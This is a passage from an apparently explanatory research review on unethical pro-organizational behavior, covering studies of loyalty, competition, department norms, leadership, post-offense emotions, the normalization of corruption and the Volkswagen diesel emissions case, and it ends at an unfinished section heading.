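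UPB correlated at 0.46 with concern for the company and at 0.56 with the wish to impress. The two motives correlated at only 0.16 with each other, so caring about the company was largely separate from wanting to look good. Each motive was also more strongly linked to UPB when the other was strong. UPB rose by 0.30 for each point of concern for the company among salespeople with a strong wish to impress, and by 0.16 among those with a weak one.

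When researchers ask about concern for the company directly, instead of inferring it from attachment, it predicts UPB nearly as well as concern for one's own image does. This is better evidence for the prosocial account than anything in the averages of Steele and colleagues. But the study covers one company, and Cheng and colleagues expect similar results mainly in organizations that emphasize personal striving and encourage employees to stand out. In such organizations, even a salesperson who cares only about the company has constant reminders that a sale will also make him look good.

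Pooled data on these people's other work behavior and attitudes are similarly mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, combined 55 studies with 18,074 participants. People who committed more UPB also did more helpful work beyond their job descriptions, with a correlation of 0.226. That fits devotion to the employer, but it also fits self-interest, because helping makes a good impression. They also had more negative attitudes toward their work (0.242), which we would not expect of devoted employees unless the wrongdoing itself had worsened their attitudes.

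Steele and colleagues respond to the dispute by revising the definition of UPB to allow for both motives. The usual questionnaire does not measure the intention that the older definition requires. The phrase "If it would help my organization" describes what the act would achieve, not why the person would do it, so a ruthless salesperson who expects a commission can agree with every statement. Since researchers have been counting such people all along, it is better for the definition to include them. However, this makes UPB harder to distinguish from selfish misconduct that happens to profit the employer. The engineer who hides a test she botched only to protect her bonus should still fall outside the definition.

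To separate the motives, researchers would have to vary who benefits. Suppose the engineer has already accepted a job elsewhere, owns no shares in the valve company and is sure nobody will ever find out what she left out. If she still omits the failed test so that the company can keep its contract, ordinary self-interest can't explain her choice. If she would omit it only while her bonus depended on the contract, loyalty explains little. Experimenters could randomly assign people to situations in which only the company gains, only the employee gains, or both do. In ordinary working life these benefits usually overlap, especially for employees who own part of the company, as some staff at AI labs do.

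If the pride the departing engineer will feel when the company does well counts as self-interest, the self-interest account becomes true by definition, since nearly everything people choose to do satisfies some wish of theirs. A more useful test is whether she would accept a real loss, or give up a real benefit, for the company's sake, but the UPB questionnaire doesn't measure this.

### Pressure from the team

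Both accounts explain UPB by the character of the individual employee, and one result from the Chinese textile company suggests that this may be a mistake. The 252 employees worked in 24 teams, and about 63 percent of the variation in their willingness to commit UPB was between teams, so people on the same team gave very similar answers. For individual character to explain this, selfish or devoted employees would have to be unusually concentrated in certain teams.

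Lee and colleagues suggest that a team may develop a norm of bending the rules, and that members go along because they fear exclusion. A manager who pressures everyone would produce the same pattern, which would be an example of what Wang and colleagues call compulsory UPB. The quality of employees' relationships with their supervisors correlated with UPB at 0.49, compared with 0.28 for identification with the company. Unlike identification, it remained significant when Lee and colleagues analyzed all their measures together. Some UPB that seems to come from loyalty to the company may therefore come from loyalty to a supervisor or fear of one.

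This result comes from one company, and the British sample can't confirm it because those participants had no managers or colleagues in common. But it matters for preventing UPB, because if the engineer's whole team leaves out failed tests, replacing her with someone less loyal or less ambitious won't help much.

### How far to trust the numbers

Almost all of these figures come from employees' self-reports, which could bias the correlation in either direction. People who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both identification and UPB, which makes the link look stronger than it is. But the most loyal employees may be the least willing to admit anything that reflects badly on the company, which would make the link look weaker. Nobody has shown which bias is larger. Asking supervisors instead wouldn't solve the problem, because employees who mislead customers may well hide it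 from their supervisors too. Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both defend self-reports by arguing that other people can't judge such conduct accurately.

Measuring willingness instead of conduct also complicates comparisons. In their second study, Lee and colleagues asked participants how often in the past year they had done things that harmed their employer, but only whether they would be willing to act unethically on its behalf. Status striving predicted UPB but not harmful acts, which could be partly because the study compared intentions with reported behavior.

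In both of their studies, Lee and colleagues measured entitlement in the first round of data collection, and identification and UPB together in the second. The correlation of 0.28 between identification and UPB therefore gains nothing from the two-round design. The contrast with the 0.74 for entitlement is more striking because that correlation does span the two rounds. In the meta-analysis of 410 studies, research design significantly changed the strength of the link between stress and UPB.

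The samples also do not represent the world's employees. The two studies with unusually high correlations, 0.74 for entitlement and 0.56 for the wish to impress, each took place in a single Chinese company. Mishra, Sharma and Verma (2024), in *Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior Across the Cultures*, pooled 91 articles with 36,664 participants but covered only 16 countries. They found that national culture affects how strongly UPB correlates with job satisfaction, reciprocity and other factors, and that more hierarchical and more collectivist societies are more conducive to UPB.

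Sixteen countries are too few to say with much confidence which features of a culture matter, because hierarchy and collectivism often occur together. But if culture matters at all, any pooled average depends partly on where researchers collected their data, and 0.188 may be a poor guide for an employer in, say, Denmark. Researchers are slowly covering more countries. Santalla de Banderali, Malavé and colleagues (2025) surveyed 652 employees in Ecuador and Venezuela for *Unethical pro-organizational behavior in Hispanic American contexts* and found support for most of their hypotheses.

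Journals tend to prefer positive results, so a meta-analysis limited to published articles can overstate a link. Mishra and colleagues used only published work. Dadaboyev and colleagues also searched a database of dissertations, which counts in favor of their estimate and may be one reason it is modest.

None of these correlations shows that identification causes UPB. A considerate manager might make employees both more attached to the company and more willing to cover for it. UPB could also increase identification. Zou, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, pooled 49 samples with 83,810 participants and found that positive feelings after UPB, such as pride, can strengthen identification with the organization. They count a sense of entitlement among these feelings, so some of the link between entitlement and UPB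 could also come from UPB increasing entitlement.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own study and recommend measuring UPB at the start as well as at the end, so that researchers can see whether motives predict any change in it. The engineer who saved the contract by leaving out a failed test may become prouder of the company afterward. A researcher who first surveyed her a month later would find a devoted employee with a high UPB score, and could easily conclude that the devotion had come first.

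## Conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse the link

The correlation between identification and UPB is near zero in some workplaces and about 0.5 in others, so it must depend on something about the workplaces or their employees. Researchers have mostly studied competition with rivals, department norms, leaders' conduct and employees' character. The evidence is strongest for competition, because experimenters have observed people cheating as well as asking whether they would. It is weakest for character, because nearly all of it comes from questionnaires.

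A condition can raise UPB without changing its link with identification. Suppose a new manager at the valve company punishes anyone who reports a failed test. Every engineer may become readier to hide failures, whether or not she cares about the company. If the manager instead talks constantly about the company's survival, he may affect only the engineers who are devoted to it. The equation for reciprocity beliefs can express both cases, with a condition C in place of R:

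willingness = a + bI + cC + d(I × C)

The coefficient c measures the effect of the punishing manager, which raises or lowers everyone's willingness by the same amount. The manager who talks about survival instead changes how much willingness rises with each extra point of identification. This slope is b + dC, and d measures the manager's effect on it. If d is negative and C is large enough, the slope is negative, and the most attached employees become the least willing to do wrong. Researchers have estimated c much more often than d.

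### Competition with rivals

Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in *Blind loyalty?*, expected loyalty to make people more honest in some situations and less honest in others. They define loyal people as those who believe they should act in their group's interest because doing so is right. They argued that when the group's needs are unclear, thinking about loyalty brings to mind related virtues such as honesty. But when the group clearly needs its members to act dishonestly, loyal people feel bound to do so. Competition often makes such a need clear.

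In the first of nine studies, students at a large West Coast university met in groups of three. Thirty students discussed loyalty for ten minutes and signed a pledge to their group, while 27 discussed globalization and did not sign a pledge. Each student then sat alone with 20 grids of numbers and had five minutes to find the pair in each grid that added up to 10. Every solved grid earned 25 cents for each member of the group, including the student who solved it. The students scored themselves, handed in a slip with their total and put the worksheet in a recycling bin. Both papers looked anonymous, but they carried numbers that let the researchers match them and see who had lied.

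In the globalization group, 44 percent overstated their scores, compared with 20 percent in the loyalty group. Three more laboratory experiments had similar results. Across all four, 18 percent of the people who had discussed loyalty cheated (30 of 165), compared with 46 percent of those who had not (56 of 123).

The wording of the pledge could explain some of the reduction in cheating. In three of the four experiments, it committed signers to "preserve the principles of honor and integrity", and people who have just promised integrity may cheat less however they feel about their group. The fourth experiment addressed this with a pledge that mentioned only loyalty and a third group that discussed loyalty but pledged nothing. Cheating was still much lower in both loyalty conditions (24 and 21 percent) than in the control condition (50 percent).

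To find out whether loyalty had put ethics on people's minds, the researchers had participants complete word fragments such as T___H, which could become "truth" or "tooth". In one experiment, two-thirds of the loyalty group produced at least one ethical word, compared with a fifth of the controls. None of the 26 people who produced one went on to cheat, while 16 of the other 34 did. (The article prints 18 of 34, but its other figures show only 16 cheaters in the whole experiment, and its test statistic fits 16.)

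The pattern also appeared in groups that existed before the study. Among 90 business students in project teams, those who felt more loyal to their team cheated less. A similar pattern appeared among 89 fraternity members, but it fell just short of statistical significance. In both samples, more loyal members also said they would be more likely to report a hazing incident.

Hildreth and colleagues then varied how much people heard about competition. They recruited 120 members of four fraternities, who earned money for their house by solving the grids. Some read a message from their house president that only asked them to take the tasks seriously. Others read that their house was competing with two rivals for a big bonus, and that the competition was tough but the president knew they could win. In two online studies, with 208 and 209 participants, the researchers randomly assigned people to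 discuss either loyalty or the weather in a chat room for three minutes, and to read instructions that either stressed competition or did not. The percentages who cheated were as follows.

| Study | Loyal, competition not stressed | Others, competition not stressed | Loyal, competition stressed | Others, competition stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternities | 23 | 55 | 66 | 42 |
| First online study | 31 | 65 | 51 | 60 |
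| Second online study | 40 | 66 | 60 | 56 |

Stressing competition increased cheating among loyal people in all three studies, an effect on d in the equation, and had no detectable effect on anyone else. But the evidence that competition makes loyal people cheat more than others is weak. It comes from the fraternity study, where 66 percent of loyal members and 42 percent of the others cheated under competition, a marginally significant difference. When the researchers used the range of loyalty scores instead of dividing members into two groups, loyalty did not significantly predict cheating under competition. In the online study, the two groups cheated at about the same rate. In the two studies combined, 56 percent of loyal people and 58 percent of the others cheated when competition was stressed.

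According to the article's abstract, loyal people "cheated more" when competition was high. This is true compared with loyal people who heard less about competition, but mostly untrue compared with less loyal people facing the same competition. Competition seems to remove the honesty that loyalty otherwise brings, but it remains unclear whether it makes loyal people cheat more than less loyal people.

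The fraternity study also doesn't clearly show that competition itself caused the effect. Whichever message he read, every member could win the same bonuses for his house and knew that other fraternities were taking part. The messages differed in whether the president emphasized the competition, so the study may have measured how loyal members respond to a call from their leader. The second online study isolates the effect of mentioning rivals better, because both sets of instructions told people that better scores would earn their group more and that they could win, but only one set mentioned rivals. The valve engineer has presumably always known that her company has competitors, but she may start slanting her reports only when her manager mentions those competitors at every meeting.

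Hildreth and colleagues measured identification separately from loyalty in five of their studies, and it neither explained nor changed the effect of loyalty. Its correlation with cheating was −0.01 in the first fraternity study and −0.07 in the second. The samples were small and made up of young people, and the identification measures were not the one used in most workplace research. Still, this is some of the only evidence on identification and wrongdoing that people actually committed, and it shows no link. In surveys by Chen, Chen and Sheldon, competition strengthened the route from identification through moral disengagement to UPB. This is consistent with the loyalty experiments, but the surveys measured only what people reported about themselves.

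Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, and ended her employment in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Investigators had found multiple instances of research misconduct in four papers she co-authored, according to a summary of press coverage in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Harvard revokes tenure of embattled dishonesty researcher*. Gino told Byrne (2025), "I did not commit any academic misconduct" (*After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). The loyalty paper is not one of the four, and its acknowledgments and methods suggest that Hildreth, the first author, ran the studies from Berkeley with his own research funds. Even so, there is a stronger case than usual for an unconnected team to repeat the experiments.

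### Norms in the department

The loyal students played for a few dollars in groups that often lasted less than an hour, whereas employees who spend years in one department have time to learn what their colleagues consider normal. Graham, Resick and colleagues (2020), in *Egoistic norms, organizational identification, and the perceived ethicality of unethical pro-organizational behavior*, studied departments with egoistic norms, meaning shared expectations that offer little guidance about protecting the interests of outsiders. Drexel University gives the example of a sales agent who exaggerates what the company can deliver. In a department with egoistic norms, new agents may hear a lot about closing the sale and almost nothing about what happens to the customer afterward.

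In each of three field studies by Graham and colleagues, people who judged UPB ethically acceptable did more of it. In the second, employees in departments with egoistic norms were more likely to judge it acceptable, and this judgment accounted for the association between norms and UPB. In the third, this indirect link was strongest among employees who identified strongly with the organization.

This differs from moral disengagement, since an employee who sincerely believes that exaggerating is part of good selling has no standard against it to suspend. Appealing to her conscience wouldn't achieve much, because she thinks she is acting rightly. She would first have to learn something she doesn't know, such as how the exaggeration harms the customer.

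In the second study, supervisors rated the employees' UPB. This is a real improvement on self-reports, although a supervisor who shares the department's norms may see nothing wrong with the behavior. The third study produced the most relevant finding, the one about identification, but it went back to self-ratings.

Conduct may also shape norms. A department that has left out failed tests for years will probably come to regard this as acceptable, and a survey would then find egoistic norms alongside high UPB. At the Chinese textile company, most of the variation in UPB lay between teams, which is consistent with norms shaping behavior or the reverse.

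Norms that put financial results first may not be enough to produce UPB on their own. Resick and another group of colleagues studied what they call a bottom-line mentality climate, in which everyone understands that financial results matter and competing priorities do not. According to Drexel LeBow's *In Creating Goals and Sharing Their Vision*, this climate strongly influenced UPB, but only where employees also shared a vision they were enthusiastic about. Resick calls the shared vision "the necessary condition".

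If that is right, an inspired department poses a greater risk to the valve company than a cynical one that has the same targets and cares only about its numbers. The result resembles a positive d, with shared enthusiasm in place of identification, and it is relevant to organizations with a moral mission. However, the behaviors studied included accepting gifts or bribes as well as hiding mistakes. An employee who takes a bribe isn't obviously acting for her employer, so some of this may be ordinary corruption.

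### Leaders who set a bad example, and leaders who set a good one

Departments get many of their norms from their leaders. Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, pooled 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.275 between unethical leadership and UPB. The 95 percent confidence interval, converted back from the scale they used, runs from about 0.21 to 0.34. Unethical leadership and UPB therefore share about 7.6 percent of their variance, roughly twice what identification and UPB share in the pooled data of Dadaboyev and colleagues.

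Some of the studies grouped under "unethical leadership" covered leaders who themselves commit UPB, and others covered bosses who bully their staff, rule by command or demand perfection. A boss who lies to customers sets an example for his staff, whereas staff who lie to customers under a boss who humiliates people in meetings may be trying to stay out of trouble. Harun and Taib did not compare these kinds of leadership because there were so few studies of each. They found that 92 percent of the variability in the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so 0.275 is an average of quite different situations.

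The calculation has other weaknesses. Before Harun and Taib dropped one outlying result, the average correlation was lower, at about 0.23. A statistical test suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the published literature, although a second method detected nothing to correct. Three of the 20 results are averages from an earlier meta-analysis, and they supply 2,223 of the 6,892 participants, or nearly a third. Harun and Taib excluded the studies behind those averages to avoid counting anyone twice, but the averages are still a poor substitute for the original data.

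Despite these problems, some positive association seems likely. A few of the studies were experiments in which people read about a leader, which at least rules out the possibility that dishonest staff attract dishonest bosses. The meta-analysis estimates c in the equation but not d, so it doesn't show whether a bad leader has more influence on employees who identify with the organization. Identification could also matter among leaders. Harun and Taib cite a 2021 study by Schuh and colleagues in which leaders who identified strongly with their organization, and were prone to moral disengagement, condoned UPB and rewarded staff for bending procurement rules.

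Wang and Li (2019), in *Moral Leadership and Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, found that moral leadership had almost no overall effect on UPB in two Chinese samples, one of 161 business students and one of 205 employees of a trading company. Participants rated whether their supervisor was, for example, impartial to everyone. These ratings correlated with the participants' own UPB at 0.03 in the first sample and 0.06 in the second.

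Wang and Li argue that a moral supervisor has two opposing effects on people's willingness to do wrong for him and the organization he represents, and that these effects nearly cancel. People admire him and come to identify with him, which makes them more willing. They also learn from his example to take responsibility for their actions, which makes them less willing. The indirect effect through identification with the supervisor was 0.232 among the students and 0.129 in the company, while the indirect effect through taking responsibility was −0.125 and −0.058, respectively.

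If the valve engineer's manager were the most upright person she had ever worked for, she would hate to see him lose the contract, but she would also know that he would never leave out a failed test. Whether she leaves it out may depend on whether he has said anything about test reports. This is speculation, since Wang and Li did not ask what supervisors say, but it would explain how the same manager could make her either more or less likely to omit the test.

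The measure of responsibility is weak. Wang and Li wrote its three statements themselves, including "I would be responsible for my mistake". The average score was above 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 in both samples, so nearly everyone claimed to be responsible, and the scores may reflect how people like to describe themselves more than how responsible they are. Participants also reported their responsibility, identification and UPB in the same questionnaire, so the data don't establish which came first.

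Leadership also has opposing effects in a larger body of data. *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior* (2023), the meta-analysis from which Harun and Taib took their three averages, found that ethical leadership lowers UPB by reducing moral disengagement but raises it by improving the relationship between supervisor and subordinate. Employers therefore can't rely on ethical leadership to prevent UPB. Abusive and authoritarian leadership raise UPB by encouraging moral disengagement, but they partly offset this by damaging the relationship, which makes employees less willing to do wrong as a favor.

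Transformational leaders, who inspire people with a vision of what the organization could be, may pose a related risk. Wang and Li cite a study of such leaders by Effelsberg, Solga and Gurt among those linking positive leadership to more UPB through stronger identification. That study also considered followers' own disposition toward ethical or unethical conduct. On the identification account, the leader raises identification (I in the equation) without changing the slope, so the effect should be small in an average workplace. If we take the pooled correlation of 0.188 as causal, which is generous, a leader who raised identification by half a standard deviation would raise UPB by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect would be much larger in a workplace where the slope is steep.

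How a leader presents the situation may matter as well as leadership style. Graham and Ziegert, in *The Effect of Leadership Style, Framing, and Promotion Regulatory Focus*, found that leadership style affected UPB when leaders talked about avoiding losses but not when they talked about achieving gains. The effect held only for followers with a low promotion focus, meaning people less motivated by hopes of advancement and gain. This fits the fraternity studies fairly well, because devoted members take both "we could lose this contract" and "our rivals are ahead of us" to mean that the group is in danger and needs something from them now.

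A separate literature covers personal devotion to a leader. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leader charisma influences unethical prosupervisor behavior via leadership identification and organizational identification*, surveyed 515 employees of small and medium-sized firms and found support for a link between a leader's charisma and unethical acts on that leader's behalf. Such acts can conflict with the organization's interests, so not all of them count as UPB.

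### Character, profession and culture

Moral courage may weaken the link between identification with a supervisor and UPB. Wang and Li measured moral courage with statements such as being willing to confront peers who act unethically. Among the business students with little moral courage, UPB rose steeply with identification with the supervisor (a coefficient of 0.56). Among those with a lot of it, the coefficient was 0.12 and not reliably different from zero. The pattern was similar in the trading company, at 0.34 and 0.10, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant there.

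This is one of the few direct tests of d for a personal trait, although it concerns attachment to a supervisor, not to the organization. It also comes closer than the other studies to testing overidentification, because someone who would confront her colleagues has kept her independent judgment. If the result holds, strong attachment does little harm in people who can still refuse. Moral courage by itself hardly predicted UPB in the trading company (a correlation of 0.02), so it seems to matter mainly by weakening the effect of attachment.

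Moral identity, the importance a person places on being moral, should work in much the same way, and people who score high on it generally report less UPB. Harun and Taib cite a 2018 study in which subordinates were especially likely to follow a leader's UPB when they identified strongly with the leader and had a weak moral identity. But people's descriptions of their own morals are a poor guide to what they do. In the first online study by Hildreth and colleagues, participants' ratings of how ethical they were had a correlation of 0.00 with whether they cheated. In one of the laboratory experiments, a questionnaire adapted from the standard measure of moral identity correlated with cheating at −0.03. Participants filled it out after they had the chance to cheat, and it asked how their behavior during the experiment compared with their ideal, so it isn't a fair test of moral identity as a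 lasting trait. The result does suggest that people who have just cheated may still be satisfied with their own honesty.

Some people may identify with an organization in a way that the usual questionnaire can't detect. In 2015, Benjamin Galvin, Donald Lange and Blake Ashforth proposed the idea of narcissistic organizational identification, in which a person sees himself as the core of the organization instead of seeing the organization as part of himself, as people ordinarily do. A founder who identifies this way would agree that the company's successes are his successes, as a devoted engineer would, but he might see nothing wrong with using the company for his own ends, because he sees no difference between the company and himself. The proposal is theoretical, but it has something in common with the finding that entitled employees are more willing to commit UPB, especially when they identify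 strongly with the company.

A profession could weaken the link by giving people a second set of standards. Among Payne's 281 civil engineers, identification with the employer had practically no relationship with UPB, and Coppins found much the same among accountants. Both professions have codes that put honest reporting above the employer's convenience, which could explain these results. However, neither study included a comparison group from outside the profession, so other features of the samples could be responsible. Payne also found that engineers who were more absorbed in their work were less prone to moral disengagement, which suggests that caring about the job and caring about the employer may have opposite effects.

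Individuals can hold collectivist values, but researchers often study collectivism as a feature of whole countries. Mishra and colleagues drew 175 correlations from their 91 articles and compared 16 countries using Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. UPB appears to be more common in cultures that score high on collectivism, hierarchy and what Hofstede called masculinity, roughly an emphasis on achievement and competition. The masculinity finding would fit the fraternity results, but 175 correlations across 16 countries average only about 11 per country, spread over several different causes of UPB. A country's score is also a poor guide to a particular employee, since the valve engineer may live in an individualist country but work in a department where people put the team first.

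In the table below, confidence refers to the effect as each row states it.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Type of study | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty without stress on competition | Less cheating | Experiments with real cheating, Hildreth and colleagues | Moderate, pending repetition by another team |
| Stress on competition | Removes the honesty that loyalty brings | Same experiments, plus surveys | Moderate |
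| Stress on competition | Makes loyal people cheat more than others | One fraternity study; two online studies found no difference | Low |
| Egoistic department norms | More UPB, most of all among strong identifiers | Three field studies, Graham and colleagues | Moderate for norms, low for identification |
| Unethical leadership | More UPB; effect on the link unknown | Meta-analysis, mostly of surveys, Harun and Taib | Moderate |
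| Moral leadership | More UPB through identification with the supervisor, less through responsibility | Two surveys, Wang and Li | Low |
| Transformational leadership | More UPB through identification | Earlier research cited by Wang and Li | Low |
| Moral courage | Weakens the link between attachment to a supervisor and UPB | Two surveys, Wang and Li | Low to moderate |
| Professional standards | May remove the link | Surveys without a comparison group, Payne and Coppins | Low |
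| Collectivist or hierarchical culture | More UPB | Meta-analysis across 16 countries, Mishra and colleagues | Low |

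## How wrongdoing for an employer is repeated, concealed and copied

The engineer leaves the failed valve out of her report, and the company keeps the contract. She may feel guilty about the customer, proud of helping the company, or both. Researchers study these feelings because they might predict whether she will make amends, work harder for the company or leave out another failure. Colleagues who notice have to decide whether to report her, say nothing or do the same.

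### Guilt and pride

Zou and colleagues describe four patterns in how employees feel and behave after UPB. An employee who feels guilt or shame may try to compensate, which is called moral cleansing. For example, someone who hid a product's defects from customers might suggest ways to improve it. Or he may get used to doing wrong and do more of it, which is called the moral slippery slope. An employee who feels proud or entitled may put in extra effort for the company, which Zou and colleagues call the conscientiousness effect. Or he may think he has earned some leeway and behave worse. This is an example of moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing, or being credited with, something good. Here the employee sees the UPB itself as the good deed, so the engineer who saved the contract might feel entitled to pad her expenses.

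Across the 34 pooled articles, people who committed more unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) reported more of nearly every feeling measured. The correlations were 0.26 with pride (7 samples), 0.29 with guilt (17), 0.34 with shame (7), 0.31 with anxiety (8) and 0.34 with entitlement (22). Only emotional exhaustion showed no reliable link (−0.09, from 5 samples). A workplace's ethical climate may affect which feeling is stronger. Zou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which UPB led to more pride where the climate was weak and more shame where it was strong.

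The 2026 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues also examined how these feelings relate to conduct. The table compares its average correlations with those of Zou and colleagues.

| Feeling | Conduct | Name of the pattern | Zou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, such as guilt | Better | Moral cleansing | 0.295 | 0.110 |
| Negative, such as guilt | Worse | Moral slippery slope | 0.233 | 0.053 |
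| Positive, such as pride | Better | Conscientiousness effect | 0.321 | 0.114 |
| Positive, such as pride | Worse | Moral licensing | 0.237 | 0.138 |

All four of Zou and colleagues' averages are reliably above zero, but only one of Li and colleagues' is, the one linking positive feelings to better conduct. The results probably differ because Zou and colleagues' definitions sort findings by their direction. A study in which guilty employees help more counts as moral cleansing, and one in which they help less counts as the slippery slope. Averages calculated this way will be positive whatever guilt's overall effect. Zou and colleagues also included entitlement, which may explain part of the gap in the last two rows. By Li and colleagues' figures, the engineer's guilt is a very weak predictor of whether she will offend again.

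Li and colleagues also found that UPB correlates at 0.232 with deviant behavior at work, meaning conduct that breaks the organization's own norms and threatens it or its members (15 samples, 95 percent confidence interval 0.127 to 0.331). The correlation between UPB and extra helpful work is almost the same, so people who deceive customers for the company tend to be both more helpful and more troublesome inside it. However, their category of deviant behavior includes deceiving customers, which is often UPB itself, so part of the correlation may come from counting the same behavior in both measures.

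Feelings explain little of UPB's link to either helpful work or deviant behavior. Positive feelings account for only 0.034 of the 0.226 correlation between UPB and helpful work, and neither positive nor negative feelings reliably connect UPB to deviant behavior. Li and colleagues argue in their discussion that pride leads to deviance, but their own estimate for that path is 0.012 and not statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that some people bend rules regardless of who benefits.

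Both meta-analyses have other weaknesses. Zou and colleagues rated only three of their 34 studies as high quality, and most of the research comes from China. They warn that people may report guilt because it seems the proper thing to feel. Their total of 83,810 participants can't be right, since the largest sample they report had 674 people, and 49 samples of that size would total only 33,026. The error seems to affect the figures for pride, guilt and shame, where as few as seven samples supposedly contain nearly 70,000 people. It probably hasn't distorted the averages much, because their method gives samples fairly similar weights when results vary this widely.

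An employee may also repeat the act to hide the first one. If another valve fails next month and the engineer reports it, the customer may ask to see the earlier test records. She can avoid this by leaving out the second failure too. Worry about being found out is enough reason to do so, even if she feels neither proud nor guilty, and each omission gives her more to hide.

### Colleagues who notice

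Suppose a second engineer compares the test log with the report and sees that a valve is missing from the report. He would know that stealing a valve was wrong, but his colleague has helped the company they both work for, so he may not be sure whether what she did was wrong or brave. Zou and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people who saw others commit UPB felt admiration or disgust. Those who felt admiration were more likely to help the person, while those who felt disgust might report or avoid them.

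*The Role of Employee Honesty and Loyalty* (*Group & Organization Management*, 2026) uses this ambiguity to explain how single acts of UPB become institutionalized, or part of how an organization normally works. In its process model, observers respond differently because the act is both wrong and helpful, and their honesty and loyalty shape whether they report, tolerate or copy it. The second engineer may report the omission if he cares most about honesty. If he cares most about loyalty, he may say nothing, and the first engineer learns that she can do it again. A new colleague who sees that neither of them objects may assume the omission is normal practice, even though nobody decided it should be.

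Researchers still have to test the model. Loyalty doesn't always conflict with honesty, which complicates the model. In the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, loyal people cheated less than others when nobody stressed competition. Loyalty might therefore lead the second engineer to report the omission in a calm year but hide it when a rival is bidding for the contract.

How observers respond also depends on who commits the act and why they think that person did it. Wen and colleagues surveyed 204 pairs of leaders and subordinates at a large Chinese financial organization, in three rounds four weeks apart. The leaders rated their own UPB and Machiavellianism. Among highly Machiavellian leaders, more UPB was associated with more unethical behavior by subordinates, through moral disengagement. Among other leaders, it was associated with subordinates doing more extra work to help, through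 stronger identification with the organization.

Wen and colleagues argue that when a leader acts unethically for the organization, subordinates see him as sacrificing himself for it and trust him more. A manager who lies to customers out of apparent devotion may therefore gain more devoted staff, who could be readier to excuse the next lie.

Employees may also copy leaders they don't admire. *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior* (2018) suggests that people learn from leaders what counts as right in their organization, and that seeing leaders do wrong changes how likely they think they are to be punished for doing the same. Even an employee who doesn't care about the company can conclude that such behavior goes unpunished.

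### When wrongdoing becomes routine

Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described this process in 2003 and called it the normalization of corruption. In their account, as Aizawa (2019) explains in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, corruption begins with leadership and then becomes embedded in the organization's routines. It continues through institutionalization, rationalization and socialization, which reinforce one another and must all be present for corruption to last.

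University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* gives Anand's example of a national pharmacy chain that defrauded Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people. Medicare denied 10 percent of claims because of its own errors, which it did not correct. Instead of disputing the denials, a pharmacy official decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The company rationalized this as taking only what it was owed. The duplication became part of how staff processed claims and continued long after the official had left, with a data entry operator who did not know why she was entering every tenth claim twice.

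At first, the arithmetic behind the official's excuse is nearly right. A hundred genuine claims become 110, Medicare denies 11 of them, and the pharmacy gets paid for 99. But if Medicare halves its error rate, it pays about 104 or 105 claims for every 100 genuine ones. The operator keeps duplicating claims because nobody has told her what the duplicates were for. She isn't committing UPB, because she doesn't know she is doing anything wrong. An organization can therefore keep cheating for its own benefit after everyone who meant to cheat has left.

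Socialization can also draw newcomers into wrongdoing they know about. According to the University of Arkansas, experienced staff encourage newcomers to identify with them and to attribute any misgivings to naivety. They may praise a newcomer who goes along as "aggressive" or "loyal". If he resists, they first pressure him to conform, then try to make him quit by insulting or ostracizing him. Those most likely to object are therefore also most likely to leave, so a survey of the remaining staff could find both strong loyalty and high levels of unethical pro-organizational behavior even if neither had caused the other.

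Unlike the 2026 model, Ashforth and Anand's older model also covers corruption against the employer, such as theft. In the 2026 model, observers are already loyal when they encounter wrongdoing, while in the older one, loyalty is partly a compliment the group uses to win newcomers over. The older model better explains how wrongdoing survives staff turnover, but the 2026 model better explains why decent colleagues tolerate it early on, before a corrupt group exists to pressure them.

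### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In about 2006, James Liang and others in Volkswagen's diesel development department in Wolfsburg, Germany, began designing a new engine. They soon realized that it could not both satisfy customers and meet stricter American emissions standards. They planned software, known as a defeat device, that would recognize an official test and make the car run cleaner during the test than on the road. Liang admitted this when he pleaded guilty, so we can rule out an engineering error.

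Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States under the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies, which the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* lists as conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice; and importing goods using false statements. In its plea agreement, the company admitted that an agreed statement of facts was true and that it was legally responsible for its employees' acts.

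Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. According to the indictment, as reported by Automotive Fleet, one man ran engine development from 2007 to 2011, and another ran it from October 2011 to 2013 before becoming head of development for the Volkswagen brand. A third led the team that developed the first engine allegedly fitted with the device, and two others worked in quality management and product safety. The accusations are not findings of guilt, but if they are correct, the scheme outlasted a change of leadership in engine development, as Ashforth and Anand's model would predict.

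Volkswagen employees hid the software from the regulators whose tests it was designed to cheat. According to one of the court papers described in the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, executive management was briefed on the issue in July 2015 and "authorized its continued concealment". The statement Volkswagen agreed to does not mention this meeting. One employee eventually confirmed the wrongdoing to the authorities, against supervisors' instructions, but the deception continued. An in-house lawyer warned staff that they were about to receive a notice requiring them to preserve documents, and engineers were told to check theirs.

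Volkswagen gained years of sales from cars it could not legally have sold as they were. It then paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle the government's civil claims, which together came to about $7,300 per car, not counting settlements with owners or the damage to its reputation. It also had to accept an outside monitor.

### Loyalty, orders and careers at Volkswagen

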